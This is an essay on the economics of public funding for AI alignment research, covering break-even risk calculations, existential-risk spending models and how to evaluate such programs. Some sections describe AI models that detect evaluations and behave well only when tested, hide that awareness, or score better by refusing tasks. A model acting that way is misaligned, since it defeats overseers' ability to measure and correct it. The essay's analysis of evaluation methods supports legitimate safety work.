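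ChatGPT's growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that mistrust is holding AI back in general. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users by October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, even though alignment was not solved then and still isn't. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and is now a leader of alignment research at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet truly superhuman.

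Alignment research could matter a great deal for the most valuable uses of AI, such as those in hospitals, even if it had no effect on the total number of people who use AI. Someone who lets a chatbot suggest recipes may not want it to read their medical scans, and a hospital needs better evidence than a home cook does before relying on AI. But hospitals also worry about privacy, cost, legal liability and ordinary mistakes, and survey questions about trust in AI can't separate these concerns from fear that a system will pursue the wrong goal.

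In experiments published in 2015 by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people who had watched a statistical model make errors were less likely to choose its forecasts over a person's, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. Reducing visible errors should therefore increase use. But the experiments used simple forecasting tools, and companies already have a strong reason to correct errors that their customers can see.

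The problems that alignment researchers worry about most are harder for customers to notice. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of testing, users have no bad experience to put them off, so fixing the fault gives them no reason to use the model more. To gain their trust, the developer would have to show them convincing evidence that the fault is gone. Researchers could test the government's claim by giving such evidence to randomly chosen hospitals or companies and measuring whether they use AI more than the others do.

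RLHF probably increased adoption, but mainly by making models useful. Usefulness is a more plausible route from alignment research to economic growth than trust, and it is also the route companies are most willing to pay for.

### What companies will fund anyway

Companies have reason to fund alignment methods that bring in customers, so government funding for those methods would add little. OpenAI's own research gave it such a reason in 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones, at least for the company's customers. Alignment teams still do product work. Anthropic says on its *Alignment* page that its team studies the risks of AI and also develops the ideal personality for Claude, the company's assistant.

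Companies have found uses for interpretability, which once looked like an exception because understanding a neural network had no obvious customer. Hammond wanted the government to pay for it for that reason. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a tool built from two language models. One turns the activity inside a neural network into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training brings the reconstruction close to the original. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

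The long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to explain fully how neural networks work. In December 2026 the team announced that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Developers can't rely as much as before on reading a model's written reasoning, since newer models can solve harder problems without writing their thoughts down. Anthropic also needs to explain why its models have misbehaved. It now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

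Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others, explains why. So two of the leading companies now fund practical interpretability research and are doing less of the ambitious kind.

A government could fund the research these companies have left behind. Arrow expected companies to neglect this kind of research, since it takes a long time and rivals could use the results. But the companies may also have left because the work was going badly. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, and public money won't make it easier. Both explanations could be true. The first makes the research a good candidate for public funding, but the second makes it unlikely to succeed.

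Companies give some results away. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the code for their method and working versions for popular open models, so other researchers can use the method even though no government paid for it. But companies are less likely to publish evidence that their products are unsafe, or to fund tests that would delay a release.

The table applies this reasoning to different kinds of alignment work. The judgments in the last column are rough.

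| Kind of work | Why a developer would pay | Why it might not | Case for public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Customers prefer them | Little reason not to | Weak |
| Monitoring the company's own models | It avoids scandals and lawsuits | Some harm falls on outsiders | Moderate, mainly for sharing the tools |
| Explaining neural networks completely | It might lead to better tools later | Slow, uncertain and easy to copy | Strong if the research can succeed |
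| Independent tests of commercial models | Good results reassure customers | Bad results reduce sales | Strong |
| Methods for systems smarter than people | The company may need them one day | There is nothing to sell yet | Strong, after allowing for philanthropy |

Some researchers doubt that the work in the last row needs much help. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer, writes that alignment is much easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. If so, companies may solve most of the problem while improving their products. Leike and Evan Hubinger, both at Anthropic, think the crucial difficulty will be overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK's AI Security Institute likewise warned that methods suited to today's models may not work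 on later ones. Companies can't learn how to handle a new kind of failure from products that haven't had it.

### Philanthropy and the supply of researchers

Philanthropies, like companies, can fund alignment research in place of the government. In July 2026 a new nonprofit called Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as calling it the organization's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. The grant is more than four times the total funding of the UK's Alignment Project.

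Resolution plans to do the kind of research that companies have least reason to fund. According to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its researchers will look for theoretical and experimental grounds for much higher confidence that a system is aligned, or for evidence that this is hard to achieve. Resolution also expects much more philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public.

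Other private money already reaches independent research. The nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, with philanthropies among its main supporters. OpenAI explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it contributed to the Alignment Project to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading companies.

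This makes additionality harder to show. A government that funds a strong theoretical project in 2026 may only save a philanthropist the expense. It would add more by funding projects that philanthropists have turned down for lack of money, or by providing something they can't, such as access to classified information or the legal power to examine a company's models. A public program could also be worth having as a more independent source of money, even if it added little to the total. Resolution depends on one funder for now, and several of the expected donors owe their fortunes to the companies whose products the researchers would be judging.

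The field may lack researchers more than money. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The hiring condition suggests that Coefficient Giving wasn't sure Resolution could find enough good people. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer but can't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. A government paying ordinary public salaries would struggle to hire the same researchers, and if it paid enough to compete, much of its budget could go to people already doing alignment research.

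A government that spends $30 million a year can fund 60 researchers at $500,000 each, including computing. If 30 of them would have worked on alignment anyway, the program adds only 30, at $1 million each. Suppose 15 of those 30 would otherwise have been making AI more capable and 15 would have been doing mathematics or economics. Anyone who justifies the program by growth has to subtract the value of the work all 30 would have done. People who want AI to advance more slowly would count it as a benefit that the first 15 left capabilities research, though their old employers would probably replace some of them.

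Grants can avoid some of this competition by recruiting from other fields. The Alignment Project funded economists such as Bergemann and Morris, who were less likely than machine-learning engineers to have been doing alignment research already. Funding doctoral students also adds researchers, though they take years to train.

Resolution wants to automate part of its theoretical research and expects to spend heavily on AI models that help with the reasoning. If that works, additional money can buy more research without hiring many more people, and a public program would raise salaries less than Goolsbee's findings suggest. But researchers still have to check whether AI-generated arguments are sound, and the people who can do that are the ones alignment funders are competing to hire.

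## Justifying the program by its own goal

An alignment program could have no economic spillovers at all and still be a good use of public money, provided it made a disaster less likely. Alexander Whalley, who helped to measure the economic effects of the space race, advises valuing missions by their goals. For alignment research, that means valuing the harm it prevents:

*net benefit = (reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm) + spillovers − cost*

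The reduction in risk is the difference between the risk with the program and the risk without it, so it excludes whatever companies and philanthropies would have achieved anyway. Spillovers can be negative, for instance when a program hires people away from more valuable work. If the research also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, the reduction shrinks, and the program may even increase risk.

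Nobody can measure the reduction in advance, but it is easy to calculate how large it would have to be. Setting the net benefit to zero gives:

*break-even reduction = (cost − spillovers) ÷ size of the harm*

Officials can then ask whether they believe the program would do at least that much. The UK government calls this kind of figure a switching value and tells officials to calculate one for the most important assumptions.

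### A $1 billion program

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's current figure is $14.2 million, from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes.

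The table applies it to a $1 billion program with no spillovers and counts only American deaths. The last column shows how much of the danger the program would have to remove if the chance of the disaster were 1 percent.

| Deaths in the disaster | Value of the harm | Break-even reduction | Share of a 1 percent risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | $142 billion | 1 in 142 | 70% |
| 1.3 million, the US toll of Covid-19 | $18.5 trillion | 1 in 18,500 | 0.5% |
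| 340 million, the US population | $4.8 quadrillion | 1 in 4.8 million | 0.002% |

The last value is about 160 times what the American economy produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. But the program would cost only about $3 per American. At the official value, a person would pay $3 to avoid a 1 in 4.8 million chance of death.

A tiny break-even figure doesn't mean that the program will reach it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of disaster, and a 10 percent chance that the researchers find a method that works. Developers have a 50 percent chance of using it, and it would then remove a tenth of the danger. There is also an 80 percent chance that someone else would have found it in time. Multiplying these guesses gives a reduction of 1 in 100,000:

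*1% × 10% × 50% × 10% × 20% = 0.001%*

That is more than enough to justify the program if the disaster would kill everyone, but not if it would kill 1.3 million people. In the second case, the program would cost $1 billion and prevent expected harm worth $185 million.

After subtracting production costs, what companies would have done anyway and the researchers' other work, a cautious estimate of spillovers might be 30 cents for each dollar spent, but the true figure could also be a loss of 30 cents. The next table adds each possibility, in millions of dollars.

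| Deaths in the disaster | Expected harm prevented | Net benefit, no spillovers | With $300 million gain | With $300 million loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 1 | −999 | −699 | −1,299 |
| 1.3 million | 185 | −815 | −515 | −1,115 |
| 340 million | 48,280 | 47,280 | 47,580 | 46,980 |

The spillovers don't change the decision in any of the three cases. They would change it only if the program prevented harm worth between $700 million and $1.3 billion. For a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, that means lowering its probability by between about 1 in 26,000 and 1 in 14,000, and nobody can estimate the effect of alignment research that precisely.

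An advocate could instead use the $7.43 per dollar that Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate for nondefense research. At that rate, spillovers would cover the program's cost several times over even if the program prevented no harm. But the figure is an average for nondefense research, so it gives no reason to prefer alignment to other research. If the money comes out of another research budget, the formula should include only the difference between the two programs' spillovers.

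### What officials may count

British and American officials can't put every claimed benefit into such a calculation. The American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal agencies' spending plans for the president. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (OMB, 2025) revoked guidance from 2023 and restored a version from 1992. An OMB memo (2026) confirms that agencies still use the 1992 version.

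| Claimed benefit | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs on the program | Generally no, because the workers leave other jobs | No, because analysts generally assume full employment |
| Further spending by staff and suppliers | No | No |
| Productivity gains from new ideas | Yes, with evidence | Yes, if they would not have occurred anyway |
| Deaths prevented | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits to people abroad | Normally no | Reported separately |

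Both governments therefore accept real knowledge spillovers and reject the totals that input-output models produce. The UK government allows an exception on jobs if the evidence is compelling and the department's chief economist approves. It also tells officials to assume that buying more from an industry does not raise national productivity, though producing and spreading new ideas might. Officials have to raise a program's estimated costs and lower its estimated benefits because people who propose programs tend to be too optimistic.

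OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) accepts public goods and harm to outsiders as reasons for a program. It also tells agencies to compare alternatives, including doing nothing, and to plan regular evaluations. If a subsidy replaces similar work that would have happened anyway, the agency must count the displaced work as a cost or leave out the matching benefit.

The two governments differ more in how they discount future benefits. OMB discounts all benefits of public investment, including lives saved, at 7 percent a year, while the UK government uses 1.5 percent for life and health. If a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 were ten years away, a $1 billion program would have to reduce its probability by about 1 in 9,400 under the American rule and about 1 in 15,900 under the British one to justify its cost. The American rule makes programs that prevent distant harm harder to justify,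 but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people would die.

The UK government usually judges defense proposals by cost-effectiveness, comparing the costs of different ways to meet the same goal, because nobody can reliably price an increase in national security. Officials could judge alignment research the same way.

### How much would be worth spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to work out how much a country should spend on the danger that AI will kill everyone. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as great, so a comparable sacrifice might be reasonable.

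The comparison is only suggestive, as Jones says. The pandemic was short, and the 4 percent may not have been the right amount. People who stayed home were also protecting themselves from a disease that was already killing people around them.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides ten years of income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of the ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. More spending lowers the probability, but each dollar does less than the one before, and some of the risk remains however much people spend. They should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety:

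*share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Jones first multiplies three rough figures: an effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that the risk falls by 0.01 percent when spending rises by 1 percent; a risk of 1 percent; and a value of life of 180 years of consumption. The result is 1.8 percent of GDP. The full model gives much larger answers.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
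|---|---:|
| Baseline: 1% risk, half of it removable | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9 |
| Spending half as valuable, because a life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5 |

Jones also tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the combinations and zero in a third, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said 1 percent of GDP was more than $310 billion a year.

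However, the larger figures conflict with the paper's own value of life. Jones values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, or about 12 percent of GDP a year for ten years. In the baseline, money can remove only half of that risk, so removing that half would be worth 6 percent of GDP a year. Spending 15.8 percent to remove only some of it can't be the best choice. The conflict seems to come from a unit error in the March 2025 version of the model, which treats a benefit worth 0.6 years of income as if it were worth 0.6 decades.

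Correcting this makes the benefits ten times smaller relative to the costs, and the baseline then supports no spending. In the baseline, Jones assumes that spending a full year of GDP, around $30 trillion, would remove only half of the removable risk. At that rate, even the first dollar buys only 40 cents' worth of safety. The rough calculation still supports spending, because a tenth of 1.8 percent of GDP is more than $50 billion a year.

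Spending a lot can therefore still be justified after the correction, but only if the risk is higher or the research is more effective. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A risk of 5 percent would raise the return on the first dollar from 40 cents to $2.

Effectiveness is even less certain. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 9 million, whereas the guesses in the earlier example imply a reduction of 1 in 100,000. The first billion could well reduce the risk by far more than the baseline assumes, since few people work on alignment and some promising ideas are probably untested. But no evidence settles which estimate is closer to the truth.

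### Replies and later models

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, agrees that society should invest much more, but doubts that it will. She looks at what governments pay to prevent another threat to everyone, an asteroid collision. The United States has spent at most about $3 billion on asteroid defense, including a 2022 test in which NASA changed an asteroid's path. By Chevalier's rough estimate, this spending reduced the chance of losing the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, which is like saving 4,080 lives. That comes to about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the value per life that Jones uses.

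The low figure shows how little governments have been willing to pay, which doesn't tell us how much they should pay. It also depends on Chevalier's assumption that more money would have bought more safety at the same price. If $3 billion was enough to do most of the safety work needed, the figure is low because that work was inexpensive.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions whether the loss of humanity equals the sum of individual deaths, and asks about catastrophes that kill nobody, such as an extreme concentration of power. Both points could make the harm larger than Jones assumes. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself, so their cost includes any benefits of AI that they delay or prevent.

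Jones may also have overstated the likelihood of harm. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such models assume a misaligned superintelligence would hurt people, without considering what it would gain from it. If some misaligned systems would leave people alone, the chance of disaster is lower than the chance of misalignment.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use a different method and reach an answer as large as Jones's. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if its probability is as low as the most optimistic experts think, and they conclude that underinvestment in alignment research is "colossal." But they compare risky AI with AI that is certain to turn out well, so their figure is the value of complete safety and can't show how much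 safety a research budget would buy.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a more recent model, which measures the resources used for safety research in computing power. An AI company can take that computing power either from its customers or from its work on more capable models. In one scenario, safety research reduces the services customers receive during an 18-month race by 11.5 percent and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan presents these figures as scenario results, not forecasts, and they depend on the assumption that computing power reliably produces safety knowledge.

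### Who else would pay?

A large benefit to society doesn't by itself justify public funding, since others might pay. Blomquist and colleagues explain that they may not, because one country's safety from a runaway AI system doesn't reduce another's, and nobody can exclude a country that contributed nothing. Each government is then tempted to let others pay.

For example, suppose that a $1 billion program would reduce the chance of human extinction by 1 in 20 million. At $14.2 million a life, that reduction is worth about $240 million to the United States, so an American official who counts only Americans would reject the program. But it would save about 410 lives on average across the world's 8.2 billion people, so it would be worth funding if a life is valued at more than about $2.4 million. Every country acting alone would therefore turn the program down, even though they should all want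 it.

Companies face a similar problem. Jones describes their race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that everyone slow down but keeps going because the others will keep going too. He suggests that a tax on AI chips could pay for safety research.

There are several situations in which alignment research would not be underprovided, or in which more research money would not solve the problem:

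- One country gains enough to pay for everything. If the same program reduced the danger by 1 in a million, it would be worth $4.8 billion to Americans alone, and the rest of the world would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues note that great powers may provide safety in this way while pursuing their own interests.
- The method also makes a better product, so companies pay for it, as they did for RLHF.
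- The harm would fall mainly on a company's own customers, who could sue it or leave.
- Good methods exist but the least careful developer won't use them. More research would then do less than a law or an inspection.

The method can also be hard to share. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a government may not want to publish some safety measures because they advance AI capabilities or require advanced ones.

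### Judging a reduction nobody can see

The most obvious difficulty with this approach is that no one will ever observe the reduction in risk. Suppose a program lowers the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If no disaster happens, there probably wouldn't have been one without the program either, and if one does happen, the program may still have been a good bet.

Governments face the same problem when they pay for armies to deter wars. But military planners can study past wars and astronomers can count asteroids, while nobody has a record of AI systems escaping human control and killing large numbers of people. The estimates Jones uses are opinions, and Lashkari notes that critics say the survey behind them was framed by people already worried about extinction.

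The break-even figure doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it helps clarify what people disagree about. Someone who rejects the $1 billion program has to think that the harm is limited, that the risk is minute or that research won't help. Evidence can bear on parts of each claim. An evaluator can check whether researchers have found a method and whether developers use it, but can't check the chance of extinction.

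### Huge harms and tiny probabilities

Valuing the harm at $4.8 quadrillion could justify almost any project. If a consultant claims that a $1 billion conference has a 1 in a million chance of saving the country, its calculated expected benefit is almost $5 for each dollar spent. Adding the value of all future generations would make even more absurd projects look worthwhile.

Jones's argument doesn't rely on future generations, but leaving them out reduces the problem without solving it. A better reply is that a program has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. When two programs would reduce the same danger, the size of the harm cancels out of the comparison. If $1 billion spent on alignment research lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 and $1 billion spent on inspecting AI companies lowers it by 1 in 50,000, the inspections are the better choice, and both are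 better than the conference, whether the disaster would kill a million people or everyone.

The comparison should also include slowing AI development, an option a government would miss if it compared only research grants. In Gan's model, taking computing power from capability research gives researchers more time to learn about safety, but customers wait longer for better AI. Whether this sacrifices less than taking computing power from another source depends largely on how much customers would gain once the race is over.

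Large stakes also magnify mistakes. If a program has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction and an equal chance of causing it, its expected benefit is zero. Such harm is plausible. A reader commenting on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, observes that many people who try to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing it. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, so the title means that funding should be over 1,000 times as high.) A program with a huge potential benefit therefore needs a convincing account of how it would work and why it wouldn't backfire.

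Some people would rather plan for the worst plausible case than for the average, which Lashkari raises as an alternative to Jones's method. This approach favors spending when the doubt is about how dangerous AI is, but not when the doubt is about whether the research helps, because in the worst case the research doesn't help.

### Paying in stages

The same commenter asks how much risk reduction a dollar buys. Jones has to assume an answer, and in the random combinations he assumes that spending a full year of GDP would remove between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk. Spending may reduce risk only a little if there are too few good researchers, or if the problem can't be solved in time at any price.

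A government can limit its losses by paying in stages. Suppose that a line of research costs $1 billion and has a 20 percent chance of working, in which case it prevents harm worth $3 billion. Paying for all of it at once loses $400 million on average. But if the first $100 million would reveal whether it works, the government can stop there when it doesn't:

*−$100 million + 20% × ($3,000 million − $900 million) = $320 million*

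This kind of flexibility has turned a bad bet into a good one, which is why the UK government recommends considering it when a proposal is very uncertain. This fits Howell's finding that small early grants to energy companies did more than large later ones.

But the gain depends on the first test being accurate and run honestly. If half of the methods that don't work pass it anyway, the government spends $900 million on each, and the average result falls from a gain of $320 million to a loss of $40 million. Alignment is especially vulnerable to this because a method may pass every test on today's models and fail on more capable ones. Funding in stages also takes time, so a government that expects dangerous systems within a few years may have to fund several approaches at once and accept more waste.

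### Operation Warp Speed

The US government did this during the pandemic. In May 2020 it announced Operation Warp Speed, whose goal was to have 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. It had committed about $18 billion by the end of 2020. It backed six vaccines of three types, paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and promised to buy the doses. Pfizer took no money for development but had an advance order for 100 million doses, worth $1.95 billion.

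The first two vaccines received authorization in December 2020, but the program missed its target by a wide margin, with only about 64 million doses released by the end of January. Two of the six vaccines never received authorization in the United States, and others arrived late. An official judging each contract separately could have called several failures.

Defenders of the program could justify it by the lives it saved, without counting jobs in vaccine factories. It cost $18 billion, which is the value of about 1,550 lives at the Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million per life. In January 2021, more than 3,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19. Pfizer would probably have produced a vaccine without the program, so the government deserves credit only for the time it saved and the additional doses. But saving even a few weeks would have been worth the cost. Whatever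 scientists learned about making other vaccines the same way was an additional benefit.

Operation Warp Speed is a good model for defending an alignment program and for funding rival approaches at the same time. It is less useful for judging whether the money would work. Scientists had studied coronavirus vaccines for years, and the government knew what it wanted to buy. Companies could also find out within months whether they had succeeded, whereas no one can run a similar trial for a disaster that has never happened. In Pfizer's main trial, 162 people who received a placebo caught Covid-19, compared with 8 who received the vaccine.

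## How to measure whether a public alignment program works

A government can check whether an alignment program's grants lead to sound research, whether developers use the results, and whether their models then behave better.

The program's leaders should publish a plan for judging the program before they spend any money, because later they will know which measures make it look good. Chase Econometrics, for example, had about 60 versions of its NASA equation to choose from.

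The plan needs a goal the program could fail to reach. "Make AI safe" is too vague for anyone to say the program has failed. A better goal would be to find a way to detect deception that still works on models released two years later. The plan should also name the outcomes, the comparison group, the date of each review and the results that would end the funding.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does some of this in another grant scheme, the Challenge Fund. According to AISI's *Grants*, the institute asks applicants for research that would not otherwise occur and promises to pay them in arrears as they report on milestones. That helps to prevent waste, but all the evidence comes from people who want the money and so have a reason to say that their research depends on it. AISI also needs to know what happens to similar applicants who don't get a grant.

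### What to measure

The table gives one measure for each kind of outcome. The review dates are suggestions.

| Outcome | Measure | When to check | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research produced | Share of projects whose main result an outside team can reproduce | Two years after the award | Choose an easy question |
| Methods adopted | Number of leading developers using a funded method in their main models, confirmed by an inspector | Four years after the award | Use it briefly, or in name only |
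| Safer behavior in deployed systems | Serious failures per 10,000 real tasks, for the same model with and without the method | At each major release | Make the model refuse more tasks, or behave well only when it recognizes a test |

Even the research itself is hard to judge. In *New Science’s Report on the NSF*, a review of the US National Science Foundation, Faherty (2026) finds no rigorous and widely accepted way to measure the quality of scientific output. Citations are easy to count, but an alarming result can attract them whether or not it is right. A result that an outside team can reproduce is probably real, but it may still be trivial. Reviewers should therefore grade the importance of each project's question before anyone knows who has won a grant. A project that convincingly rules out an approach should count as a success, or applicants will avoid risky ideas.

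Researchers often don't know whether anyone uses their work. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who develop safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. Many were unsure whether their benchmarks were being used as intended, or at all. An evaluator would have to ask the companies and check their answers, especially since companies that helped pay for a program may like to report that they use its results. The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to top models, which would help with checking, but a model's behavior may not reveal how the company trained it.

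To measure whether a method makes a model behave more safely, evaluators should compare the same model with and without it. Comparing this year's model with last year's would mix the method's effect with every other change, and the newer model could look less safe simply because it can do more. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 in this sense, since GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon. A program could therefore make every model it reached safer while AI as a whole became more dangerous.

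### Safetywashing

Some safety scores rise without any safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They weighted the tests so that this single score captured as much of the difference between models as possible, about 71 percent. Then they checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. In the table, 100 percent would mean the same order, zero would mean no relationship, and a negative number means more capable models tended to be less safe.

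| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Progress on supervising AI that reads long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Understanding of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get around safeguards | −31.4% |
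| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 67.5 percent, so the top four benchmarks look much like capability tests themselves. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the safety benchmarks they studied. They call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing," and warn that researchers have a reason to do it when they apply for grants. A program that promised higher TruthfulQA scores from next year's models could probably have met that target without funding any research.

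These benchmarks can still help judge a method, because their correlations with capability come from comparing different models. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, alignment training raised two models' TruthfulQA scores while their mathematics scores fell, so greater general ability is unlikely to explain the gain. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow a rule to hold the model fixed, since people have ignored such rules before, and they prefer benchmarks that don't track capability. But a funder can write the rule into its grant agreements.

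Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a "counterproductive" guide for safety research, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The two benchmarks they classify under alignment record which answers people or other models prefer. Neither tests whether a model hides its intentions, which is closer to what many alignment researchers worry about.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias," often ranked the models quite differently. One popular bias test agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, and it is often the only bias test that companies report for a new model. Weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because bias takes many forms. But a program that promises to reduce bias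 without naming the test can choose a favorable one later.

A poor scoring rule can also reward a model that does nothing useful. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks models to read records of what AI agents did and decide which were unsafe. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. The benchmark's main score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" therefore gets:

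*score = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69*

Giving the same answer for every record scored higher than 5 of the 21 real models, all of which could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe records would fix this, because a constant answer would then score only 0.5.

Wang and colleagues also found that, among their first seven models, those better at recognizing safe records in R-Judge tended to do worse on a test of refusing harmful tasks (correlation −0.64). The correlation disappeared when they had 18 models, so an evaluator who looked only at the first seven might have reported a trade-off that wasn't there.

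### Models that recognize a test

Even a good benchmark can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes errors in both directions. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 tasks unless it recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, the evaluator will see only 1 failure in 1,000 tests, a tenth of the true rate. A funded method that only taught the model to recognize the other 10 percent would appear to have eliminated the failures.

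Models do seem to distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six models and found that, in all six, a simple statistical tool could use them to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they act on it. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

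Counting such remarks isn't enough, since models may recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that models can behave more safely after learning about evaluations in training, even if they never mention being tested. The problem also has no simple correction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models in which different signs of test awareness were only weakly related, so a model that scores low on one may score high on another.

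That is why the measure in the first table uses real tasks. A developer could give the new method to a randomly chosen half of its users, and outside reviewers could examine a sample from each half without knowing which was which. This requires the company's cooperation and strong privacy protections. It also can't show what a model would do in a rare, dangerous situation, so evaluators will still need artificial tests for those. They can make some of the tests obvious and others realistic, and distrust the results if the model behaves differently in the two kinds.

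### Drawing lots

The most reliable comparison group comes from a lottery. Reviewers fund the clearly outstanding applications, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots among the rest. Any later difference between the winners and losers of the draw is due to the grants or to chance.

Reviewers give up less by doing this than it may seem, because luck already decides many borderline cases. Haining Wang's *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) cites a study of 2,705 applications to an Australian funder, 620 of which won grants. When the researchers simulated different sets of reviewers, 59 percent of the winners lost in some of the simulations.

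Scores still have some predictive value. Wang found that, among 10,625 papers rejected by a computer science conference, those with higher average scores were later cited more than a random selection. A lottery among all rejected applications would discard that information, so it makes more sense to limit the draw to applications within a narrow range of scores.

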